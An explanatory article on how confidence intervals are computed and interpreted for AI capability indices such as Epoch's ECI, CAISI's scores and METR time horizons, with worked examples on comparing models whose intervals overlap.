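# Confidence intervals on AI capability indices, and what they allow us to say about dates and gaps

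## What a capability index is and what its interval says

A capability index gives each AI model a single number, estimated from its scores on many tests. Research groups and governments use these indices to say how fast AI is improving and how far one group of developers trails another. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or a paid interface. Epoch's main finding was that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

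To check whether "four" is right, we need to estimate, on one scale, how capable the best open-weight model was on a given day and how capable the closed models had been on earlier days. We also need to know how far off each estimate might be, and we need a rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch noted that a stricter rule gives six months from the same data. At the start of the same month, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading American models. The figures don't directly contradict each other, since CAISI compared countries and used different tests, but a reader could reasonably wonder how reliable either one is.

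### Why one test is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually the share of tasks that a model solves. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. Epoch AI estimates that saturation usually takes one to three years.

In Epoch's mathematics data, each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the OTIS problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Almost none of the progress between the two models would have been visible on GSM8K alone. The OTIS problems, in turn, were too hard to separate GPT-4 from Gemma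 2 9B, a small model that also scored 1%. By spring 2026 they had become nearly too easy to measure further progress, with all four models in CAISI's comparison scoring between 90% and 100% on the 2025 set.

Scores also bunch together before they reach the ceiling. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both scored 91% on GSM8K, but they were six points apart on Epoch's index, which also draws on harder tests.

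No single benchmark covers the frontier for long. The frontier on any date is the highest score that any released model has reached by then. An index gets around this by joining benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them. If one model was tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, the shared benchmark B lets us place A and C relative to each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method is still new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a single scale mainly because it is simple, and says that ways of joining benchmarks remain largely untested.

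### Three scales and what a step on each one means

The ECI rests on a formula that links a model's capability to the score one should expect from it on a given benchmark:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))
```

A model's capability is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that level, so one more ECI point raises the expected score more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Between ECI 140 and ECI 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

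Epoch AI fixes the ECI's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The scale has no natural zero, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The average gap between open and closed models in the May study was 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

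The CAISI scale is based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. CAISI states that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. It also labels its scores "Elo", after the chess rating. Under the usual Elo convention, 400 points multiply the odds by 10, so 200 points multiply them by 3.16. CAISI's "3x" looks like that figure rounded. With 400 more points, a model's chance at a task would rise from 10% to about 53%. CAISI gives each task its own difficulty but not its own slope, so a given gain in points multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, unlike in ECI. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap corresponds to about fourteen times the odds of solving a task.

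METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model's chance of success against the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster than the person would. The model's chance of success can also differ between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third,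 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On METR's scale, every doubling counts equally, so going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from four to eight. The original paper found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is the same saturation problem on a different scale.

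The ECI and the time horizon can be roughly matched. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, steady progress appears as a straight line in ECI points and an ever steeper curve in hours. The difference comes from the units, so the steepening curve alone is not evidence that progress is accelerating.

### Point estimate, standard error and confidence interval

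Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and a model answers 240 of them correctly. The point estimate, or single best value, is 60%. Another 400 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure, maybe 58% or 63%. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a share p measured on n questions, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 55% to 65%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

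The "95%" describes how often the procedure works. If a hundred testers each drew their own 400 questions and calculated an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The other five or so testers would have no way to tell that their intervals missed it. This assumes, among other things, that the questions are independent draws from one large pool.

The interval is a range for the model's average score, though people often take it to hold 95% of the model's results. If we split the 400 questions into forty batches of ten, the model will get four right in some batches and eight in others, well outside 55% to 65%. With 40,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about half a point either side, but scores on batches of ten would vary as widely as before. Epoch similarly warns that the 90% bands on its chart of expected benchmark scores cover the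 average score to expect at a given ECI, and that individual models may fall outside them. In the data behind that chart, Llama 4 Maverick and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.03 ECI points apart, but they scored 21% and 9% on the OTIS problems.

Another common mistake is to treat every value inside the interval as equally likely. If errors follow a bell curve, the data fit the central value about seven times as well as they fit either end of a 95% interval. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon paper wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). That seems right, since both values are near the estimate, but it doesn't make 20 hours as plausible as 5.

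### Where the estimate sits, and which level the interval has

Index scores often don't lie in the middle of their intervals, unlike the estimate in the invented example. Epoch's May 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 150.00, with an interval from 146.38 to 157.62. The interval extends 3.62 points below the estimate and 7.62 above, so its middle is 152.00. Shortening this row to "150 ± 5.6" would move the whole interval down by two points. Other rows also have more room above the estimate than below. GPT-5.5, for example, is at 158.22, with 2.79 points below and 7.62 above. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is uneven too, even when measured in doublings, with about 1.4 below the estimate and 2.1 above.

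Epoch sets GPT-5's score at 150 by definition, and in the current version of the index GPT-5 has no interval. Epoch now rescales every possible solution so that the two anchor models score exactly 130 and 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The May intervals are probably 90% intervals, but this is an inference, because Epoch labelled the columns only "ECI CI low" and "ECI CI high" and stated no level for them on that page. On the same page, Epoch gave a 90% interval for the average gap between open and closed models (7 to 11 points). The columns in Epoch AI's table of September 2026 are labelled "90% CI", and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also uses 90%. Calling 146.38 to 157.62 a "95% interval" would have no support in Epoch's documentation.

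The confidence level matters because publishers use different ones, sometimes with the same ± sign. Epoch AI explains that its charts of single benchmarks show plus or minus one standard error. CAISI's "800 ± 28" for DeepSeek V4 Pro is a 95% interval, which on a bell curve is nearly twice as wide as an interval of plus or minus one standard error.

| Published figure | Range around the estimate |
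|---|---|
| Epoch AI, charts of single benchmarks | one standard error either side (about 68% on a bell curve) |
| Epoch AI, ECI table of May 2026 | level not stated, probably 90% |
| Epoch AI, current ECI method | 90% credible interval |
| CAISI, index scores | 95% confidence interval |
| METR, time horizons | 95% confidence interval |

Epoch now uses credible intervals, which come from Bayesian statistics. Given the model and its assumptions, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies inside a 90% credible interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. Widening a 90% interval by about a fifth makes it roughly comparable to a 95% one, because on a bell curve the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way and the 95% interval extends 1.96. If the interval for GPT-5 was at 90%, its width of about 11 points would become about 13. This conversion is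 only a guide because the intervals here are so lopsided.

Even a correct interval for one model's score is not enough to support a claim such as "four months behind". Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, has an index score calculated from benchmark scores that each have some error. Epoch's May table lists the index score as 151.60, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, is at 159.35. The difference is 7.75 points, and its uncertainty can't be determined from the two separate intervals alone. Converting the points into months requires finding the date when the closed frontier was at Kimi's level, which depends on the scores of older models, and those are also estimates.

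## How the interval around an index score is calculated

The interval of about 11 points around Kimi K2.6's score comes partly from ordinary testing error, because the model answered a limited number of questions on each benchmark. It also reflects disagreement between benchmarks, since Epoch fitted a single capability level to scores that implied several different ones. The testing error can be checked by hand.

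### The standard error of one score

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. To see where the 2.0 comes from, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, its average result is p. A correct answer differs from that average by 1 − p, and a wrong one differs by p. The variance, which is the average squared difference, is therefore:

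```
p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)
```

The variances of independent answers add, so the number of correct answers out of n has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The score's variance is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error used in the 400-question example.

For GLM-5.2, the standard error is √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) = 0.0199, or 2.0 percentage points. The formula also reproduces CAISI's figures for the other four models in that row, from 1.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 95% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from about 87.5% to 95.3%, and three of the other four models scored inside it.

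### Related questions and repeated runs

Adding the variances is correct only if the answers are independent. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified has 489 programming problems from only 12 code repositories. A model that handles one repository well will probably solve many of its problems. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0, which is what the formula gives for 489 independent problems.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions in such cases. For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Twelve equal repositories would have about 41 problems each. With groups this large, even a correlation of 0.05 would triple the variance and raise the standard error from 2.0 to about 3.4 points. The 0.05 is invented and the real repositories differ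 in size, so 3.4 is only an illustration. The correction matters most when we want to predict how the model would do on other repositories.

Running the same questions several times also creates groups. CAISI probably pooled repeated runs on its set of 30 OTIS problems, judging from the reported figures. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 ± 0.8, but a single run can't produce 98.6%, because one mistake in 30 lowers the score to 96.7%. The formula with n = 30 also gives a standard error of 2.1 points, not 0.8. Seven runs counted as 210 separate answers would fit, since 207 correct answers give 98.6% with a standard error of 0.8 points. The same assumption fits the other models' figures in that row.

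Repeated runs reduce the luck in the model's answers, but not the luck in which 30 questions the test contains. Suppose GLM-5.2 made three mistakes in 210 answers. If they fell on three different questions, the standard error calculated from the 30 question averages would still be 0.8 points. If all three fell on the same question, it would be 1.4 points.

### Why the formula fails on small sets

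GPT-5.5 answered all 30 OTIS problems correctly, and CAISI reported its score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The formula gives zero whenever p = 1, however few questions there are. But a model with a true success rate of 90% would answer all 30 correctly about once in 24 attempts, so a perfect score on 30 questions is weak evidence that a model's true success rate is 100%.

The usual 95% interval also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Near 100% on a small test, the possible scores bunch up against the ceiling and the bell curve is a poor fit. With a standard error of 2.1 points, GLM-5.2's interval on the OTIS problems would extend to nearly 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against this approximation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.)

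A Bayesian interval avoids both problems. One simple version treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, then updates on the answers. Thirty correct answers out of thirty give a 95% interval from about 89% to just under 100%.

### From scores to a capability

Neither Epoch nor CAISI feeds these standard errors into its index. Epoch fits the curve that links capability to expected score. In the notation of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that curve is:

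```
score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))
```

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b and α_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

For the paper, the researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or roughly seven scores per model. They chose the values that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on large values. In this kind of fit, each score has equal weight, whether the benchmark has 30 questions or 500.

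CAISI fits individual tasks instead of benchmark scores:

```
p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)
```

The probability p_ij that model i solves task j depends only on the model's capability θ_i and the task's difficulty δ_j. Statisticians call this a one-parameter logistic model because it has one parameter per task. CAISI chose it for its simplicity and predictive performance. Raising θ by one unit, which corresponds to 174 points on the CAISI scale, multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72.

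In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. This may partly explain why the interval was wider for GPT-5.4 mini (± 46 points) than for DeepSeek V4 Pro (± 28). GPT-5.4 mini had no score on ARC-AGI-2, the only benchmark in the abstract reasoning domain, so a fifth of the intended weight was missing.

Both formulas assume that one number can describe a model's capability, but real scores scatter around the prediction. In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If we estimated a model's capability from each benchmark separately, we would get different results. Adding questions would reduce the sampling error in each score, but it wouldn't remove the differences that come from a model's uneven ability at code and images.

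### Why scores near 0% or 100% say little

The logistic curve is almost flat near either end. Its steepness at an expected score p is α × p(1 − p). On ARC-AGI, where Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21, one more ECI point raises the expected score by about 5.3 percentage points when the model is at 50%, but by only about 1.0 percentage point when it is at 95%. We divide an error in the score by the steepness to convert it into an error in capability, so a small score error near the ceiling can become a large capability error.

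If we pretend that all 198 GPQA questions are equally difficult, GLM-5.2's 95% interval of 87.5% to 95.3% runs from about 70 points below its estimate to 110 points above it on the CAISI scale. A model that scored 50% on the same questions would have a wider interval in percentage points, from 43% to 57%, but a narrower one on the CAISI scale, about 50 points either side of its estimate.

The conversion also makes the interval lopsided. Going from 91% to 95% takes a larger gain in capability than going from 87% to 91%, so more of the interval lies above the estimate. Near 0%, more of it lies below.

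*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, works through a similar case with Epoch's data. In its toy model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives a model an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The error is about five times as large at 95% because the toy model assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, while p(1 − p), where p is the score, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. How much precision is lost near saturation depends on that assumption about noise. Epoch's current method assumes that the noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), which would make the error only about 2.3 times as large.

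For this reason, Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. If a model qualifies, Epoch also keeps its scores outside that range.

New benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the curve. If every model so far has scored close to zero, we can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. The Rosetta Stone paper warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Epoch estimates difficulties and capabilities together, so an error in one can carry over into the other.

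### The bootstrap, step by step

Once the fit has produced a capability for each model, we still need to know how much it would have changed with different data. Nobody can rerun the history of AI testing, so Epoch's May 2026 study used a bootstrap, which creates imitation datasets from the real one:

1. List every score as a row with a model, a benchmark and a result.
2. Draw rows at random until the new list is as long as the old one, putting each row back after drawing it. Some rows will appear twice or more, and about 37% won't appear at all.
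3. Fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes again on the new list.
4. Record each model's new capability.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Sort the recorded values for each model and read off two percentiles. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and the 95th.

Suppose a model has four scores that individually imply capabilities of 146, 149, 151 and 158. To keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses a plain average as the fit, so the point estimate is 151. One draw might contain 146 twice, 149 and 151, for an average of 148. Another might contain 158 twice, 149 and 151, for an average of 154. There are 256 equally likely draws, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of their averages are 147.5 and 155. The interval extends further above the point estimate than below it because one of the four scores is unusually high.

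In the real fit, the difficulties and slopes also change from draw to draw. A draw that leaves out several strong results on a benchmark will make that benchmark look harder, which changes the estimates for all the models tested on it. The set of benchmarks stays the same, so the bootstrap can't show how a different set would have changed the scores.

A model with few scores can lose all of them when the draw comes from the full list, which leaves the refit with no information about that model. The chance is about 2% for a model with four scores. For its domain-specific indices, such as the one for mathematics, Epoch AI draws separately from each model's own scores, so every model keeps at least one. It also starts these refits from about 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark difficulties and slopes and makes ten draws for each, which gives around 10,000 refits.

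Epoch's general index now uses a Bayesian method instead of the bootstrap. The method keeps the data fixed and generates thousands of combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Combinations that fit the scores well appear more often. Epoch reports the mean of a model's capability values as its ECI and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the interval. The method also estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, which the least-squares fit did not.

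### Why GPT-5 is fixed at 150 and still has an interval

The formula doesn't determine the scale, so we have to fix two values before we can interpret the numbers. If we double every slope and halve every capability and difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we add ten to every capability and difficulty, because the formula uses only the difference between the two.

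In the Rosetta Stone paper, the researchers fixed a benchmark. They set WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI instead uses those two models as anchors, so the conversion is:

```
ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)
```

OpenAI's o3 had a raw capability of 2.51, which converts to an index score of 146.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, gives 146.76.

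If Epoch applied this conversion separately to every refit, the anchors would score exactly 130 and 150 each time, and neither could have an interval. The December edition and the September 2026 edition leave the anchors' intervals blank. But the May study's table gives both anchors an interval, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs from 127.56 to 135.64. Epoch doesn't explain why in the study's notes on method.

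The most likely explanation, and it is an inference, is that Epoch worked out the conversion once, from the fit to the real data, and then used that same conversion for every refit. GPT-5's raw capability would differ between refits, so its converted score would vary around 150. The widths of the other intervals fit this explanation:

| Width of interval, in ECI points | Models to December 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
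|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (anchor) | none | 11.2 | none |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | none | 8.1 | none |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2-13B | 31.2 | 8.1 | 13.3 |

When both anchors are fixed in every refit, a model close to GPT-5 can't move far from 150 unless its results differ from GPT-5's. GPT-5.1 therefore has a narrow interval in the December and September editions. Models far below the anchors have wide intervals, because the conversion multiplies any error in the distance between the anchors. If that distance is underestimated by 10% in one refit, the score of a model 25 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops by almost 3 points.

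The May table has the opposite pattern, with wider intervals near the top. We would expect this if the scale were fixed at the low end, as it was in the paper. WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 converts to an ECI of about 87, far below the score of any recent model. Epoch also added data and changed its method between editions, so anchoring may not explain the whole difference.

If the inference is right, much of the width in the May intervals comes from scores in the upper part of the scale moving together. Kimi K2.6's interval narrowed from 10.8 points in May to 3.2 in Epoch AI's September table. The shared movement affects both models in a comparison, which is why Epoch used paired comparisons in the May study.

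The index fixes the scores of its anchor models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their capabilities are still uncertain. The intervals of all the other models include that uncertainty.

Scores can also change between editions. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.35 in May to 161.71 in September. Epoch AI notes that a new fit can shift a model's score slightly even when the data for that model haven't changed. Comparisons are therefore safer when both scores come from the same edition.

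Two indices with the same anchor values aren't necessarily interchangeable either. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, describes a version built on different benchmarks. It treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch takes the model's best score on each benchmark. Its anchor value of 150 is assigned to GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting.

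### Error bars of different kinds

The line drawn through a point to show uncertainty can stand for different quantities on different charts. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 uses several. The bars on its benchmark charts show one standard error, while those on its index chart show 95% confidence intervals. The shaded region on the index chart is also at the 95% level, but it applies to the trend line rather than to any single model. In a chart of attacks on AI agents, CAISI uses the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results from five runs.

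The four-axis index uses 80% intervals. On a bell curve, these extend 1.28 standard errors on each side of the score, so they are about a third shorter than 95% intervals for the same data.

The Rosetta Stone paper calculates its bars by moving one model's capability away from its best value until the loss, the quantity that the fit minimises, has risen by 5%. The bar shows how large a change that took. This is a reasonable way to find out which estimates the data constrain tightly, but the bars are not confidence intervals, because the 5% is a share of the fitting error and does not correspond to a probability.

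Such a bar extends roughly seven standard errors each way, assuming that the 1,324 scores have independent errors of equal size and ignoring the small penalty in the fit. The fit has 253 free parameters, so the total squared error is about 1,324 − 253 = 1,071 times the noise variance of one score, and 5% of that is about 54 times the variance. Moving a capability by z standard errors raises the total by z² times the same variance, so the total rises by 5% when z is about √54, or roughly seven. Adding hundreds of scores for other models would lengthen the bar, because the total would be larger, whereas a confidence interval would normally stay about the same or get shorter.

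## Comparing two models whose intervals overlap

In Epoch AI's May table, the intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro (155.79 to 167.47) and Kimi K2.6 (148.44 to 159.28) overlap by about 3.5 points, although GPT-5.5 Pro's point estimate is 7.75 points higher. To judge whether GPT-5.5 Pro is really ahead, we need to check whether an interval for the difference between the two scores includes zero, because neither the overlap nor the gap between the point estimates settles the question.

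### The variance of a difference

Call the two estimated scores A and B, and let a and b be their errors, meaning the amounts by which the estimates miss the true values. The error in A − B is then a − b, and its square is:

```
(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab
```

Now average each term over many repetitions of the testing. If the errors average out to zero, the average of a² is the variance of A, the average of b² is the variance of B, and the average of ab is their covariance:

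```
Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)
```

The covariance is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction, and zero when they are independent. The variances add even though we subtract the scores, because an error in either score can make the gap look too large or too small.

Suppose one model scores 100 ± 10 and another scores 115 ± 10, both with 95% intervals and independent errors. Each half-width is 1.96 standard errors, so half-widths combine as standard errors do, and the half-width for the difference is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1. The 95% interval for the difference is then 15 ± 14, or roughly 1 to 29, which excludes zero even though the models' own intervals (90 to 110 and 105 to 125) overlap by five points.

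### Why overlap is the wrong test

In this example, the two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 10 + 10 = 20 points apart, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once they are more than 14.1 points apart. The overlap check is stricter because it allows for both scores being off by their full half-width in opposite directions, which rarely happens when errors are independent.

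Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap check with the standard test of a difference. They showed that the standard test finds a difference when two intervals don't overlap, but may also find one when they do. For symmetric intervals, the result for intervals that don't overlap holds however the errors are correlated, because the half-width of the interval for the difference can't exceed the sum of the two half-widths.

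The overlap check is stricter than the standard test, so it misses more real gaps. If the two models in the example were truly equal, the overlap check would wrongly find a difference about once in 180 repetitions, and the standard test about once in 20. If the true gap were 20 points, the standard test would detect it 79% of the time and the overlap check half the time. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using overlap as a formal test unless the analyst lacks the information for a better one and knows the method's weaknesses.

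Two rules of thumb work better for a quick look at a chart. Cumming (2008) notes in *Inference by eye* that 95% intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value reaches 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero.) The intervals in the example overlap by exactly half an arm, and the p-value is 0.04. The second rule is to draw 84% intervals and check whether they overlap. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, this check came closest to a standard test at the 5% level. At 84%, the two scores become 100 ± 7.2 and 115 ± 7.2, which do not quite touch. Both rules assume independent errors and intervals of similar width.

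### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

On the CAISI scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46. Their intervals, 772 to 828 and 703 to 795, overlap, but each model's point estimate lies outside the other's interval. Taking that as proof of a difference ignores the uncertainty in one of the two scores, so it separates models too easily, which is the opposite mistake to the overlap check.

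If the errors are independent, the half-width of the difference is √(28² + 46²) = 53.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference is 51 ± 54, or about −3 to 105. This barely includes zero, so we can't say at the 95% level which model ranks higher. The 90% interval would be 6 to 96, which excludes zero, so anyone who chooses the level after seeing the scores can choose which conclusion to report. At the low end of the 95% interval, the two models have practically the same odds of solving a task, and at the high end, V4 Pro's odds are 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's.

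The result also depends on assuming that the two models' errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.12 between them would bring the half-width below 51 points, and the interval for the difference would then exclude zero. CAISI gives an interval for each model but no correlation and no interval for the difference, so we can't tell whether that interval would include zero.

V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini on six of the eight benchmarks they share, and the other two were ties after rounding. Three of those six are mathematics competitions, so the six results are weaker evidence than six unrelated tests would be. The ninth benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, affects only V4 Pro's score because CAISI had technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run, so part of the 51-point gap could come from the difference in tests. None of this casts doubt on the much larger gap to GPT-5.5, which is 460 ± 40 points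 if the errors are independent.

### Comparing two models through a third

If one open-weight model is significantly behind GPT-5.5 and another is not, it doesn't follow that the second is better than the first. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern describe this mistaken inference in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

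Gelman's blog post with almost the same title has a numerical example. One experiment finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and a separate experiment finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error. The first effect has a p-value of about 1%, while the second is no larger than its standard error. The effects differ by 15, and the standard error of that difference is 14.1. (In the earlier example, 14.1 was the half-width of a 95% interval. Here the half-width is 28.) Chance could therefore easily produce a difference of 15.

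The problem also arises when p-values are far apart. As *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out, p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 correspond to effects of 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. If these effects come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

Gelman's two experiments are separate, whereas two open-weight models would both be compared with GPT-5.5. Any error in GPT-5.5's score would affect both comparisons equally, so it cancels out when we compare the open-weight models directly.

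### Errors that two models share

Errors often cancel in the same way when two models take the same test. Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions. The first gets 260 right (65%) and the second gets 240 right (60%). If we know only the totals, we have to treat the scores as independent, and the difference is 5 ± 6.7 percentage points. With the individual answers we can do better:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
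|---|---|---|
| First model right | 205 | 55 |
| First model wrong | 35 | 105 |

Both models were right or both were wrong on 310 questions, so the difference there is zero. It is +1 on the 55 questions that only the first model got right and −1 on the 35 that only the second got right. The average is 20/400 = 0.05, and the variance of the 400 differences is 90/400 − 0.05² = 0.2225. The standard error is √(0.2225/400), or 2.4 points, which gives a difference of 5 ± 4.6 points. The same answers now show that the first model is ahead, because the models mostly found the same questions hard, so luck in how many hard questions the test contained affected both scores and largely cancelled.

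Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions. How much it helps depends on the correlation between their results. If both scores have variance V and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is V + V − 2 × 0.5V = V, half of what it would be with independent errors. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, which looks like a slip, since his formula also gives a half.)

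Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score, which means that pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference. On HumanEval (164 programming problems), two models that score around 50% must be 11 points apart to differ significantly in an unpaired comparison, and 8 points apart in a paired one. If each model answers every question many times and the results are averaged, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

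Two models on a capability index also share any errors in the benchmark difficulties and in the scale itself. To let these cancel, a paired bootstrap subtracts one model's score from the other's within each refit, before looking at the spread. Five invented refits show the effect:

| Refit | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 149 | 8 |
| 2 | 166 | 158 | 8 |
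| 3 | 160 | 153 | 7 |
| 4 | 163 | 156 | 7 |
| 5 | 158 | 149 | 9 |

The stronger model's scores range from 157 to 166 and the weaker model's from 149 to 158, so the ranges overlap. But the stronger model leads by 7 to 9 points in every refit. If we ignored the pairing, we could compare its 157 from the first refit with the weaker model's 158 from the second and conclude that the weaker model might be ahead. The variance formula gives a result consistent with the table. The two variances are 10.96 and 13.2 and the covariance is 11.8, so the variance of the difference is 10.96 + 13.2 − 2 × 11.8 = 0.56.

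Epoch AI used paired refits for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 but published only the single-model intervals. We can still calculate an interval for their estimated gap of 7.75 points under two extreme assumptions. The first is that the errors are independent. The gap would be smallest if GPT-5.5 Pro's estimate were too high and Kimi's too low, so for the lower end we combine the distance from GPT-5.5 Pro's estimate to its lower bound (3.56 points) with the distance from Kimi's estimate to its upper bound (7.68). This gives 7.75 − √(3.56² + 7.68²) = −0.7, and the same method puts the upper end at 16.5. The second is that the two scores always rise and fall together. We could then subtract the lower bounds from each other and the upper bounds from each other, and the gap would be between about 7.4 and 8.2 points.

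The truth lies between these extremes, probably well away from independence. A correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to lift the lower end of the gap's interval above zero. The overlap in the May table is therefore poor evidence that the models are level. GPT-5.5 Pro is very likely ahead on this index, though the size of its lead is less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap between open and closed models is only about 4 points wide. This also suggests that much of the error is shared, although averaging over several models narrows the interval too.

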